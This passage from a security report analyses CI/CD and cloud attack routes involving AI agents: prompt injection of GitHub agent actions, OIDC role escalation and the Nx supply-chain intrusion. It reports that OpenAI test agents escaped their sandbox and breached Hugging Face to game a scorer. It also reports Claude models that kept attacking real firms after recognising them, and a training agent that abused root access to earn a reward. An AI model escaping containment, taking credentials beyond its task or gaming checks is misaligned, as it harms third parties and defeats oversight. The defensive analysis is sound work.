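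| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Flaw: other programs kept the secrets | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | No, but a person had to assign the issue | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| Claude Code Action, app check | Issue opened by an outsider's app | Flaw: the check accepted any app | Claude App token that could write code | No, in the automated mode | Refused apps by default |
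| Claude Code Action, official example | New issue, then an edited one | Setting: strangers could start the agent | Issue token, then the Claude App token | Yes, but the example turned the protection off | Turned off public summaries and ignored later edits |
| Claude Code Action, file reading | Issue or pull request text | Both: strangers could start the agent, and the reading tool ran outside the sandbox | Anthropic key | Yes | Blocked sensitive system files |

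The Claude and Codex actions both block users without write access unless a maintainer changes that setting. For Codex, Daelman wrote that the maintainer would also have to weaken a second setting, which by default removes the agent's administrator rights. Anthropic documented the risk of letting outsiders use Claude, and told Guan that its review action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

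The researchers respond that these protections are too easy to remove. A one-line setting lets anyone trigger the Claude Code Action. Daelman found that an attacker who could start such a workflow could "almost always" leak a privileged token. RyotaK, who had reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, advised against using the setting at all.

When a vendor published the unsafe configuration itself, most of the responsibility belongs to the vendor, even though a maintainer copied the file. RyotaK wrote that many projects had inherited the wildcard from Anthropic's example. Lisichkin traced Google's vulnerable workflow to its example templates and best-practices page, and found it in at least eight other Google repositories. A warning in the documentation does little good if the example beside it turns off the protection. Cline's maintainers are more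 responsible for their workflow, because they also gave the agent a shell that issue triage did not require.

There is also evidence that the default configurations are insecure. Meged presented attacks on all three companies' agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories using default configurations. *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (Security Arsenal, 2026) gives a narrower account, in which he ran code on Anthropic's and Google's runners but only hijacked the next scheduled agent run on OpenAI's repository. Even the narrower account casts doubt on the idea that careless users cause most of these problems.

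Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. This is good advice, but an ordinary issue labeller combines all three, because it reads strangers' text, holds a key for its model and changes labels. To follow the rule, its maintainers would have to split it into separate jobs, which is more work than correcting a setting. Vendors are better placed to build in that separation, as GitHub did for its Agentic Workflows.

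The researchers also complained about how vendors announced their fixes. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that the companies paid for Guan's findings without publishing advisories or assigning CVEs, the standard public identifiers for software flaws. Anthropic rated its case 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. Without an advisory, a project on an older version may never learn that it needs to update, and tools that match versions against known flaws won't flag it.

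Google's April fix for Gemini CLI had a public advisory and, according to Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, a CVE number, so this complaint does not apply to it. But if a project's command list used the old setting name, its maintainers could have installed the patched version as advised and still been running an agent with an unrestricted shell.

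## How does a stolen pipeline credential become control of a cloud account?

The last credential that Lisichkin obtained from Gemini CLI's workflows gave access to a Google Cloud project rather than a code repository. Pipelines often have this kind of access because they deploy software as well as build it. They copy files to storage, update databases and start servers in an account with a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Someone who controls that account can read a company's customer data or shut down its product.

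Pipelines usually act in the cloud through a role, a named set of permissions that a person, program or workflow can take on. An administrator decides who may take on the role and, separately, what the role may do. A mistake in either decision can turn a stolen GitHub credential into a cloud intrusion.

### How a workflow logs in without a password

Maintainers used to give a pipeline cloud access by creating a long-lived key in the cloud account and storing a copy in GitHub as a secret. Federated login, which uses a standard called OpenID Connect (OIDC), replaces that copy with a signed statement of the workflow's identity. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the process in four steps:

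1. An administrator of the cloud account creates a role and gives it a trust policy, which sets the conditions a workflow must meet to take the role.
2. When a job runs, GitHub generates a signed statement about it. The statement contains claims, such as the repository, the branch, the event that started the run and the account that caused it.
3. A step in the job requests the statement and sends it to the cloud provider.
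4. The provider checks the statement and compares its claims with the trust policy. If they match, it returns temporary credentials for the role.

In GitHub's sample, the statement expires five minutes after GitHub issues it. The cloud credentials last longer. According to AWS, its credentials last one hour by default, and a workflow can request any duration between 15 minutes and the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between one and 12 hours. These credentials don't expire when the job ends, although GitHub describes cloud credentials as available only for the duration of the job. A deployment that finishes in four minutes can therefore leave credentials that work for almost another hour.

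A job can request the statement only if the workflow file grants it `id-token: write`. Despite its name, this permission does not let the workflow write to any resource, as GitHub explains. A reviewer who checks only what a job can change in the repository may dismiss the permission, although it makes a cloud login possible.

Any step in the job can make the request, and so can an agent with a shell, like the one in StepSecurity's example workflow.

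### Who may take the role

Suppose a company called `my-org` has a role that deploys its website. Its administrator could choose either of these trust policies:

- Any workflow in any `my-org` repository may take this role.
- Only a job in `my-org/my-repo` that runs on the `main` branch and uses the `production` environment may take this role.

The table shows which jobs could take the role, assuming that each has `id-token: write`.

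| Job | Whole organisation | One repository, branch and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Website deployment on `main`, using `production` | Yes | Yes |
| Issue-triage agent in the same repository | Yes | No |
| Test job on an experimental branch | Yes | No |
| Any job in a forgotten repository | Yes | No |
| Job in another organisation | No | No |

The organisation-wide policy is convenient because nobody has to edit it when the company adds a repository. But it also means a stranger who takes over a job in the least important repository could reach the production website.

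A trust policy that names one repository and its `main` branch would still admit the triage agent, because issue workflows run on the default branch. GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference* explains that the subject, the claim that trust policies usually check, normally consists of the repository and branch. A triage job and a deployment job on `main` would therefore have the same subject. Requiring the `production` environment in the policy separates them, because the triage job has no reason to use that environment.

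The environment requirement used to prevent administrators who relied on GitHub's default subject from also checking the branch. When a job uses an environment, GitHub puts the environment's name in the subject in place of the branch. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation* writes that people often resorted to a wildcard that accepted every job in the repository.

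AWS (2026) announced on 2 February that trust policies could check several of GitHub's other claims separately. The second policy above follows one of Akaike's examples of these checks. AWS also lists a check on the shared workflow file that a job uses, so an administrator can limit a role to one approved deployment workflow. GitHub's guide to AWS still describes custom claims as unavailable in AWS, so a maintainer who follows only that guide could miss these options.

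Even the narrow policy depends on settings in GitHub. Anyone who can change a workflow on `main` can write a job that uses the `production` environment, unless that environment has its own protection rules. GitHub recommends adding such rules, for example to limit which branches can deploy. A required reviewer would protect better against an attacker with a stolen credential that can push to `main`.

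Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reports that in 2023 several groups of researchers found companies whose roles had no subject check. Any GitHub user could write a workflow that assumed one of these roles, because GitHub signs statements for all its users and the policies didn't restrict the roles to the company's own workflows.

AWS now rejects a new or edited policy for GitHub if it doesn't check the subject. When Akaike tried to create a role without the check, AWS refused, and its error message showed that a subject pattern matching everything isn't allowed either. However, AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* explains that the rule doesn't apply to existing policies until somebody edits them. A role from 2022 whose policy hasn't been edited could still be open to every GitHub user. The rule also allows a subject check that covers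 a whole organisation.

If a company gives up an organisation or repository name, someone else may be able to register it and obtain statements with the old subject. GitHub (2026) addressed this by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject. The new format applies to repositories created after 15 July 2026, and to older ones renamed or transferred after that date. Other older repositories keep the name-only format unless their owners opt in.

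Trusted publishing on npm had a similar weakness. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that attackers could exploit reclaimed repository names. GitHub now removes a package's link to a trusted publisher if it remains unvalidated for 48 hours.

### What the role may do

A role's trust policy controls who can take the role, and a separate permissions policy sets what they can do with it. The most dangerous permissions may not look dangerous. A role that can change permissions in the account can amount to an administrator, even without AWS's ready-made `AdministratorAccess` policy. A reviewer can easily list the roles that have that policy, but the list would leave out a role like this.

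For example, a deployment role might be able to create roles and attach policies to them. Someone with its credentials could create a second role, attach `AdministratorAccess` to it and write a trust policy that lets them assume it. If the deployment role can attach policies to itself, they don't need the second role. Every step uses a permission the administrator granted, so a search for roles labelled as administrators would miss the danger.

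Permission to deploy infrastructure templates can have the same effect. CloudFormation, AWS's deployment service, creates whatever a template lists, which can include roles as well as servers and databases. It normally uses the permissions of whoever starts the deployment, or of a separate role that person passes to it. If those permissions allow creating roles and attaching any policy to them, the person deploying the template can make themselves an administrator.

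AWS requires an extra confirmation when a template creates roles. Whoever deploys the template supplies that confirmation, so it helps prevent accidents but doesn't stop an intruder.

Teams often have good reasons to let a pipeline create roles. A new service may need its own role to read a database, and a company that deploys several times a day will not want a person to set up each one. AWS documents conditions that make this safer. An administrator can require every new role to carry a permissions boundary, which caps what the role can do regardless of its other policies. Other conditions limit which ready-made policies the pipeline can attach and which AWS services can receive a role.

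These conditions leave gaps if administrators use only one of them. For instance, the condition on ready-made policies does not cover policies written directly into a role, so administrators have to separately restrict the permission to write those. The boundary is the better main control because it applies to both kinds of policy, provided that the pipeline cannot remove or edit it.

### How a poisoned package led to an AWS administrator role

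In 2025, an intruder followed this route from a developer's computer to a company's AWS account in less than 72 hours. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated the case, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes it. Google tracks the intruder as UNC6426 and has not named the company.

The attack began in the pipeline of Nx, an open-source build tool with about six million installs a week. On 21 August 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that checked pull request titles. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner lists three conditions that made the attack possible.

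Nx's workflow pasted the pull request title into a shell command and used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so an outsider's text could run as code in the main project. The workflow's token could write to the repository because GitHub narrowed its default permissions in February 2023 only for new repositories, and Nx still had the broad default. The publishing workflow accepted `workflow_dispatch`, so the attacker could use the token to start it with altered code, which sent out Nx's npm publishing token. Pillar later demonstrated a similar move from a weak workflow to a stronger one in Gemini CLI.

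Nx's maintainers nearly prevented this. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces their advisory, shows that someone pointed out the flaw on X about six hours after they added the workflow. They removed the workflow from the main branch the next day, but it remained on outdated branches, and they believe the attacker targeted one of those with a pull request. They had also underestimated the flaw because the title-checking workflow held no secrets, the same mistake Khan made when he rated cache poisoning.

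Google dates the malicious code in Nx to 24 August. According to Nx's more detailed timeline, the attacker stole the token that day and published the altered packages on 26 August. The packages stayed available for a little over four hours.

The packages contained malware that ran during installation, collected credentials, and uploaded them to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. Opening the VS Code editor while a malicious version was current could be enough to run the malware, because the Nx Console extension installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number.

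That happened at the company in Google's report. An employee opened a code editor that had the extension installed, and the malware stole the employee's personal access token, a credential that lets whoever holds it act on GitHub with its owner's permissions. Later that day, someone used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment.

AI played a small part in the intrusion. The malware tried to use a language-model tool already installed on the developer's machine to search for files likely to contain credentials, but the attackers did not hijack an AI agent in a pipeline. Wiz's *s1ngularity* names Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q among the tools the malware used across its victims.

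Google's detailed account supports a much smaller role for language models than its executive summary does. The summary states that the attackers used them to automate credential theft and to move from the developer's machine to full control of the cloud. The detailed account describes an attempt to list files, using a prompt that asked only for their locations. It does not say that the AI tool found the GitHub token, and the later steps used ordinary software.

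Two days after the infection, UNC6426 began exploring the company's GitHub environment with a tool that extracts pipeline secrets by running its own workflows. The tool exposed the credentials of a GitHub service account, an account meant for programs. On the third day, UNC6426 used that account to obtain temporary credentials for an AWS role called `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`.

The role could deploy CloudFormation stacks, including ones that created roles. UNC6426 deployed a stack whose only purpose was to create a new role and attach `AdministratorAccess` to it.

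| When | What the intruder gained | What allowed it | What could have limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of infection | A developer's GitHub token | An install script ran automatically and could read the token | Block install scripts, and use short-lived tokens limited to specific repositories |
| From day two | A GitHub service account | The intruder could run workflows that read pipeline secrets | Keep valuable secrets in environments that need a reviewer |
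| Day three | Temporary credentials for the deployment role | AWS accepted a workflow run through the service account | Require approval before a job can take the role |
| Within 72 hours | A new administrator role | The deployment role could create roles and attach `AdministratorAccess` | Remove those permissions or require a permissions boundary |

With the new role, UNC6426 copied files from the company's storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company detected the intrusion on the third day and contained it quickly, so most of this damage probably happened within hours of the AWS login.

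Google blames an "overly permissive" role, referring to the role's permissions, and does not describe its trust policy. A trust policy limited to one repository and branch might have kept the intruder out, but only if the service account could not change that branch. The remedy in the last row of the table is more dependable because it would have blocked this route to administrator access no matter which workflow assumed the role.

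If a pipeline only changes existing infrastructure, Google also advises letting it update stacks but not create them. This would have stopped UNC6426 from creating its stack, but it is weak protection on its own, because an update can also supply a new template that adds a role. The permissions to create roles and attach policies matter more, and Google recommends granting them only temporarily, after a second person approves.

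Compromised software packages are still an unusual way into a cloud account. They accounted for 3% of entry points in the cloud intrusions Google analysed from the second half of 2025, compared with 21% for stolen credentials. But anyone who obtains a suitable GitHub credential another way could follow the same route from the pipeline onwards. An outsider who misleads an agent that has shell access could start further along that route if the agent's job is already allowed to assume the cloud role.

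### What short-lived credentials protect

Federated login solves a serious problem with stored keys, which can work for years after someone steals them. Google Cloud describes a separate intrusion in late 2025 in which the attacker used AWS keys that had probably leaked in 2022. Temporary credentials leaked then would have expired within hours. Nx's npm token also still worked two days after its theft, and the thief could use it from outside the pipeline.

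Expiry does not limit what a job can do while it runs. UNC6426 did not need to steal a long-lived AWS key, because anyone who controls a trusted workflow can run it again and get new credentials. The temporary credentials also lasted long enough to create an administrator role, which remains after they expire. Cutting their lifetime from an hour to AWS's minimum of 15 minutes would help against someone who finds them in an old log, but would probably not stop a prepared attacker from deploying one template.

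Google's report describes another intrusion, at a cryptocurrency company in 2025, that Google attributes with moderate confidence to the North Korean group UNC4899. The attackers changed settings connected to the company's pipeline so that service-account tokens appeared in its logs, and took one with broad permissions. This time, they got around the token's expiry by using it to install a backdoor. They later found a fixed database password in a program's environment variables and eventually stole several million dollars.

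Monitoring can help before credentials expire. Google argues that an alert should have fired when a pipeline's role created a new administrator. Few deployments have a good reason to create one, so such an alert should produce few false alarms. It would still have to reach someone who could act before the intruder started deleting servers.

After the August attack, Nx's maintainers replaced their stored npm tokens with trusted publishing, so an attacker can no longer steal a publishing token and use it days later. That change alone might not have prevented the attack, because the attacker's code ran inside the publishing workflow and could probably have published from there. Nx therefore also requires a person to approve each release with two-factor authentication.

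Maintainers can similarly protect an agent workflow by leaving `id-token: write` out of the agent's job and granting it only to a separate deployment job. The deployment job uses a protected environment and runs after a person approves it. Before approving it, the reviewer has to check what the job will run, including any files or text from the agent.

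## What happens when an agent looks for a path by itself?

In the cases so far, a person worked out the route, and an agent at most carried out some of the steps. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models found their own way into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to attack the company.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's incident report, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. They got out of their test environment, reached the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the benchmark.

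Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Three outside researchers from Redwood Research and METR, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and reached a slightly different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to have been more interested in learning how to trick the automated scorer than in finding real solutions. According to Willison (2026), the researchers found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and that 700 of those joined the attack.

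### From public tokens to a worker's credentials

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The tokens had write access, so anyone holding one could upload a dataset under the token owner's name. This is a modest permission, since uploading datasets is an ordinary use of Hugging Face.

But Hugging Face also opens uploaded datasets automatically, for example to return the first rows of a dataset. It does this on machines it calls workers. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return files from the worker's own disk. These included its environment variables, which contained production credentials. The agent obtained them before it had run any code at Hugging Face. Within half an hour, the credentials were on the message board, and agents working on other tasks could use them.

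Later that day, the agents used a second flaw in the dataset software to run commands on a worker. OpenAI eventually counted 41 workers where the agents had run commands.

### From one worker to the cluster

Hugging Face ran these workers on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Each program runs in a pod, which is supposed to isolate it from the host machine and other programs, so an intruder in one pod should have been able to do little more than spoil some dataset previews.

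In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale uses Hugging Face's timeline to explain why the pod did not contain the agents. Pods could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a machine its own temporary credentials, so the agents could present themselves to the cluster as the machine. Hatagale notes that people rarely decide to allow this access, which is available unless someone blocks it.

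The machine's credentials were not enough by themselves. When one agent tried to use them to list other parts of the cluster and read its secrets, Kubernetes denied access. The more serious mistake was in the role of a storage driver, a program that connects disks to pods. The role could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule blocked pods configured with full access to the machine. The agents created such pods and, by Hatagale's account, gained root access (complete control) on 11 machines. OpenAI confirms root access on at least one.

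According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the agents took less than three hours to get from root access to the connector, an internal tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. They reached root at 19:53 UTC. At 20:23, they read a single stored object that contained 136 production keys, and an hour later they used one of those keys to join the company's private network. They reached the connector at 22:43.

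Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for several clusters. It had also mistakenly placed the connector's account in `system:masters`, the highest administrator group in Kubernetes. Anyone with the credential was therefore an administrator on every cluster that accepted it.

A team can easily end up with a credential like this because a tool that manages access to many clusters needs an identity in each of them, and a single shared identity is quicker to set up, much like the organisation-wide trust policies that some companies use for cloud roles. The credential also looks reasonable to someone reviewing one cluster at a time, because an access tool plausibly needs wide rights. The reviewer would have to compare clusters to notice that they all trusted the same credential, and then check which pods could read it. Hatagale recommends a separate credential for each cluster, limited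 to what the tool does there. A leak in the cluster that opens strangers' datasets would then not expose the others.

### How many clusters did the agents control?

Hugging Face and OpenAI give different accounts of how much access the agents gained. Hatagale, following Hugging Face, writes that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second, and SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* also gives two. In its summary, OpenAI lists administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and, in another, a pod with full access to its machine. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes administrative and host-level access across "multiple" clusters.

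Part of the gap probably comes from differing definitions. A pod with full access to its machine gives an intruder that machine and whatever runs on it, but not automatically the whole cluster. OpenAI also describes the agents' use of the connector credential as read-only, since they used it to list what was there. Hugging Face seems to count the rights the agents held, while OpenAI seems to count what the agents did with them.

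Hugging Face's count better reflects how dangerous the setting was, but it may still be too low. The connector listed about 54 Kubernetes destinations for the agents, and Hatagale writes that the stolen credential gave administrator access "everywhere". The agents may have stopped at two clusters because they didn't need more.

### What they did with access to the code

Another stolen key was for a GitHub App that could write to Hugging Face's source code and open pull requests. Hugging Face had put extra network restrictions on its code repositories, but the agents got past these by joining the private network with the stolen VPN key. They downloaded four private repositories.

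On 13 July, the agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request, which started the repository's CI/CD workflow. The workflow ran their code, which sent a signal to the internet. Hatagale believes the agents tried to read the runner's own token and failed. Somebody then closed the pull request and deleted its branch, and nothing from it reached a release.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. That fits awkwardly with OpenAI's later description of a changed repository and a deleted branch, unless the review covered only what remained. On the more important question the accounts agree. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected fingerprints, and they matched.

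The agents also read an internal database and opened five datasets related to the benchmarks, but they did not alter any models or datasets that customers use. Months later, researchers found more than 80,000 of the agents' scripts in public pages on a link-shortening service. Some of the scripts contained Hugging Face keys, which no longer worked because Hugging Face had revoked them in July. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports that the pages had stayed public for over two months.

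### Which steps needed a software flaw?

The agents used previously unknown software flaws to leave OpenAI's test environment, and they discovered two more in Hugging Face's dataset software. A permissions review would not have found these flaws. But once the agents could run commands on a worker, they relied mostly on permissions and credentials. noze describes the main techniques they used to move between systems as "built on identity rather than on exploits".

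| Weakness | Kind | What it gave the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Working user tokens in a public dataset | Leaked credential | Accounts that could upload datasets |
| The dataset software opened files on the worker's disk | Software flaw | The worker's environment variables |
| Those variables held production credentials | Misconfiguration | Access to production services |
| The dataset software ran text from a dataset as code | Software flaw | Commands on 41 workers |
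| Pods could reach the metadata service | Misconfiguration | The machine's cloud identity |
| The storage driver could create unrestricted pods | Misconfiguration | Root access to machines |
| Clusters shared a connector credential with the highest rights | Misconfiguration | Administrator access to at least one cluster |
| A compromised pod could obtain the GitHub App's key | Misconfiguration | Write access to source code |

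If Hugging Face had found and fixed both flaws in its dataset software, these agents would have needed another way in. Correcting the settings would not have stopped them from entering a worker and reading its files, but it would have made going further much harder.

Hatagale reports that the agents mostly asked Hugging Face's cloud provider to simulate changes, and that the provider rejected every real change they attempted. Being administrators inside Kubernetes did not make the agents administrators of the cloud account.

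### Claude models in three other companies' systems

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations without exploiting any previously unknown flaw.

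In each evaluation, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

In four of the runs, the fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target and attacked the real company. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

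Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions in its test environment that named a Python package nobody had published. It registered an account with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package under that name. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them for malware. The package took credentials from the scanner, and Claude used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

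In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. That fairly explains how the attacks began, but it does not excuse Opus 4.7 for continuing. Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour by going to such lengths to publish its package.

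The companies' weaknesses were more ordinary than Hugging Face's. They included weak passwords and services that required no login. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

### Does machine speed make ordinary weaknesses costlier?

Hugging Face's main conclusion, as noze quotes it, is that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". It gives three reasons, which Fortune (2026) also quotes: agents can test more paths than a human attacker, replace failed paths faster, and leave more evidence for defenders to interpret.

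The record supports the first reason fairly well. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, and Fortune reports that most of them failed or led nowhere. Hatagale counts 56 actions that carried data out, or about 0.3%. A person working through thousands of failures by hand might have given up, or decided that an internal storage driver was not worth the time.

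The agents used the result of one attempt to choose the next, whereas an ordinary scanning program repeats fixed tests. Their speed was less remarkable. On 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face recorded 7,677 actions, about five a minute across all the agents, and a scanning program can send far more requests than that.

The agents also shared what they found on a message board, so an agent that had never broken into a worker could start with a production credential from there. By OpenAI's count, the agents went from running code on one worker to administrator and machine-level access across clusters in under 13 hours. The human intruder who stole a developer's token through the poisoned Nx package took up to three days to create an AWS administrator role. The two companies and routes were too different for a proper comparison, but the Nx case shows that people can also move through a badly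 configured company in days.

Hugging Face used language models to reconstruct the attack in hours, and estimated that this would usually have taken days. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest.

All those failed attempts also made the agents somewhat easier to notice. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its AI-assisted monitoring spotted the intrusion. But Hatagale reports that the system didn't rate the alert as critical or page the staff on call, and the agents spread through the clusters over a weekend. Some of the damage therefore came from the slow response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one should page somebody within minutes, any day of the week.

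Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident a failure of security operations rather than a demonstration of AI capability. Horatau mainly criticizes OpenAI for letting supposedly isolated agents share a component that had network access. The criticism is sound, but it doesn't contradict Hugging Face's claim. Poor security gave the agents opportunities, and their persistence made them more likely to find and combine those opportunities.

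The models were also unusual. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. It ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by more than a factor of 100 when it ran the benchmark with the instructions and software it uses in production. This is reassuring about agents run by OpenAI's customers, but much less so about those run by criminals, who can choose their own instructions. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who already uses a system of several agents.

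So Hugging Face is probably right about the direction, though nobody has measured the size of the increase. Teams put off fixing some findings because an attacker would need to discover several other mistakes first. That was always a weak reason to wait, and it is weaker against an attacker that can keep trying after thousands of failed attempts.

### What carries over to build and release pipelines

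The agents in the Hugging Face case entered through a data pipeline, not a workflow trigger or workflow token, so some details do not apply to a CI/CD workflow. They also were not triage agents that a stranger had misled. A GitHub-hosted runner does not run inside a company's cluster, but a self-hosted runner in a company's own Kubernetes cluster would be much closer to Hugging Face's situation.

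The setup at the entry point is familiar, though. Hugging Face's workers opened strangers' files while they had access to production credentials. The security company's scanner did the same with strangers' packages, and Cline's nightly release would have done so with files from a poisoned cache. Each program's job was to handle material from outside, and it did not need most of the access it had.

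An agent in a pipeline can also start with more access than the agents at Hugging Face had. Those agents had to exploit two software flaws before they could run commands on a worker, but an agent whose maintainer gives it an unrestricted shell can run commands from the start.

An agent might look for more credentials even without prompt injection. OpenAI searched its training records and found similar behaviour in tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent needed a missing protein database file and used somebody's exposed Hugging Face token to look for it. Another had to save a post on a test website with a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with root privileges, and used them to change the time. It then received a reward for completing the task, which can teach a model to do the same again.

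These examples come from training, so they do not show how often a released coding agent would behave this way, but they suggest a risk that defences against malicious issues would miss. Suppose a maintainer asks an agent to prepare a release, and the upload fails because the agent's token lacks permission. A persistent agent might search the runner for another credential, find a publishing key that an earlier step left behind, and use it to upload the release. The maintainer would see a successful release and might never learn which key the agent had used.

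## How well do scanners find unsafe agent workflows before they run?

Many dangerous settings are in the workflow file, so a maintainer can find them before an agent runs. Static scanners read these files without executing anything and report patterns that look unsafe. They are fast enough to check every proposed change. But most of their rules concern code from strangers, and a stranger can also mislead an agent with ordinary text.

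### What rule-based scanners check

Rule-based scanners, such as the open-source tools zizmor, poutine and Scorecard, compare each workflow with a list of known mistakes. Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), scores each check from 0 to 10. OpenSSF runs it weekly on a million widely used projects.

In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026), Fares, Gamage and Baudry compared workflow scanners across ten kinds of weakness. They found that zizmor covers all ten with 23 rules. The number of rules is a poor guide to a scanner's coverage, since 28 of actionlint's 36 rules concern compatibility with GitHub's runners.

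| Mistake | zizmor | poutine | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open triggers | Flags two triggers as dangerous in themselves | Flags outsiders' code combined with a command that can run it | Flags the same two triggers if the job also fetches outsiders' code |
| Broad tokens | Flags excess permissions for a workflow or job | Flags missing permissions on risky triggers | Lowers the score if the file does not start from read-only access |
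| Unpinned components | Yes | Flags components that a project cannot fully pin | Yes |
| Outsiders' text in scripts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pinning a component means identifying it by a hash of its exact code. If a workflow uses an action's `v4` tag instead, the action's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can move that tag to different code.

The trigger rules work better for pull requests than for issues. zizmor's *Audit Rules* lists two dangerous triggers, `pull_request_target` and `workflow_run`, which starts a workflow after another one finishes. CodeQL also lists `issue_comment` among the triggers that give a workflow elevated access. Neither list includes `issues`, the event that started Cline's triage agent. Leaving it out is understandable for fixed scripts, because a new issue supplies only text, and a separate rule covers text that ends up in a script.

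The rule on text in scripts does little to protect agents. It checks for places where a workflow pastes an outsider's text into a command, but text kept out of commands can still mislead an agent, as Daelman showed with Gemini CLI.

The token rules apply to agents unchanged. zizmor's advice to maintainers is to start each workflow file with no permissions and grant each job only what it needs. poutine's *Default permissions used on risky events* explains that a missing declaration is risky even in a new project, because a new repository in an older organisation can inherit that organisation's broad default permissions.

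Scorecard is more lenient. A project can get full marks for token permissions if each workflow starts with read-only access and grants write access only to individual jobs. If a job has `actions: write`, Scorecard prints a warning but does not lower the score. That permission let Lisichkin use a triage token to start a more privileged workflow, so a project with the same weakness could still get full marks.

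Cline's triage workflow would have passed many of these checks because its token could not push code, the issue title went into a prompt rather than a script, and its trigger was not on the lists. Zizmor was more likely to flag Cline's nightly release workflow, because it has a rule against restoring a cache in a release workflow. However, zizmor's documentation describes releases as usually starting from a published release or a pushed tag, so the rule might not have recognised a nightly build started by a timer as a release.

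zizmor's developers keep adding rules, but none of the new audits that zizmor's *Release Notes* lists for versions 1.19 to 1.29 examines an agent's prompt. A simple rule for agents is possible, as sisaku-security's check for open triggers shows.

Agents that write workflows can also scan them. BoostSecurity's *Stop Letting AI Ship Time Bombs* describes a way for tools such as Claude Code to call the scanner poutine directly. A scanner should have as little access as any other program in the pipeline. Version 1.27.0 of zizmor logged any GitHub credentials it had, a defect its developers fixed in the next version.

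### Following a stranger's text

Taint analysis suits agent workflows better because it tracks where text goes. The program marks every value an outsider can write, follows those values, and raises an alert if one reaches a sensitive place. The method predates coding agents, and Argus, a research tool from 2023, used it to find code injection in GitHub workflows.

Ordinary taint analysis can't track data through a language model. It can follow an issue title into a variable and then into a command because each step copies the title, but a model's answer may depend on the title without containing any of its words.

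Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI to trace the influence of outsiders' text through the model. AWI stands for agentic workflow injection, their term for attacks in which such text influences an agent or the later steps that use its answer.

For each action, TaintAWI requires a record of which inputs become a prompt, which outputs come from the model, and whether the action can use tools. The researchers used a language model to extract these details from the action's files and documentation. In a sample of 100 actions, the extracted details matched the researchers' own answers in 95.9% of the fields they checked. They also reviewed the most widely used actions by hand.

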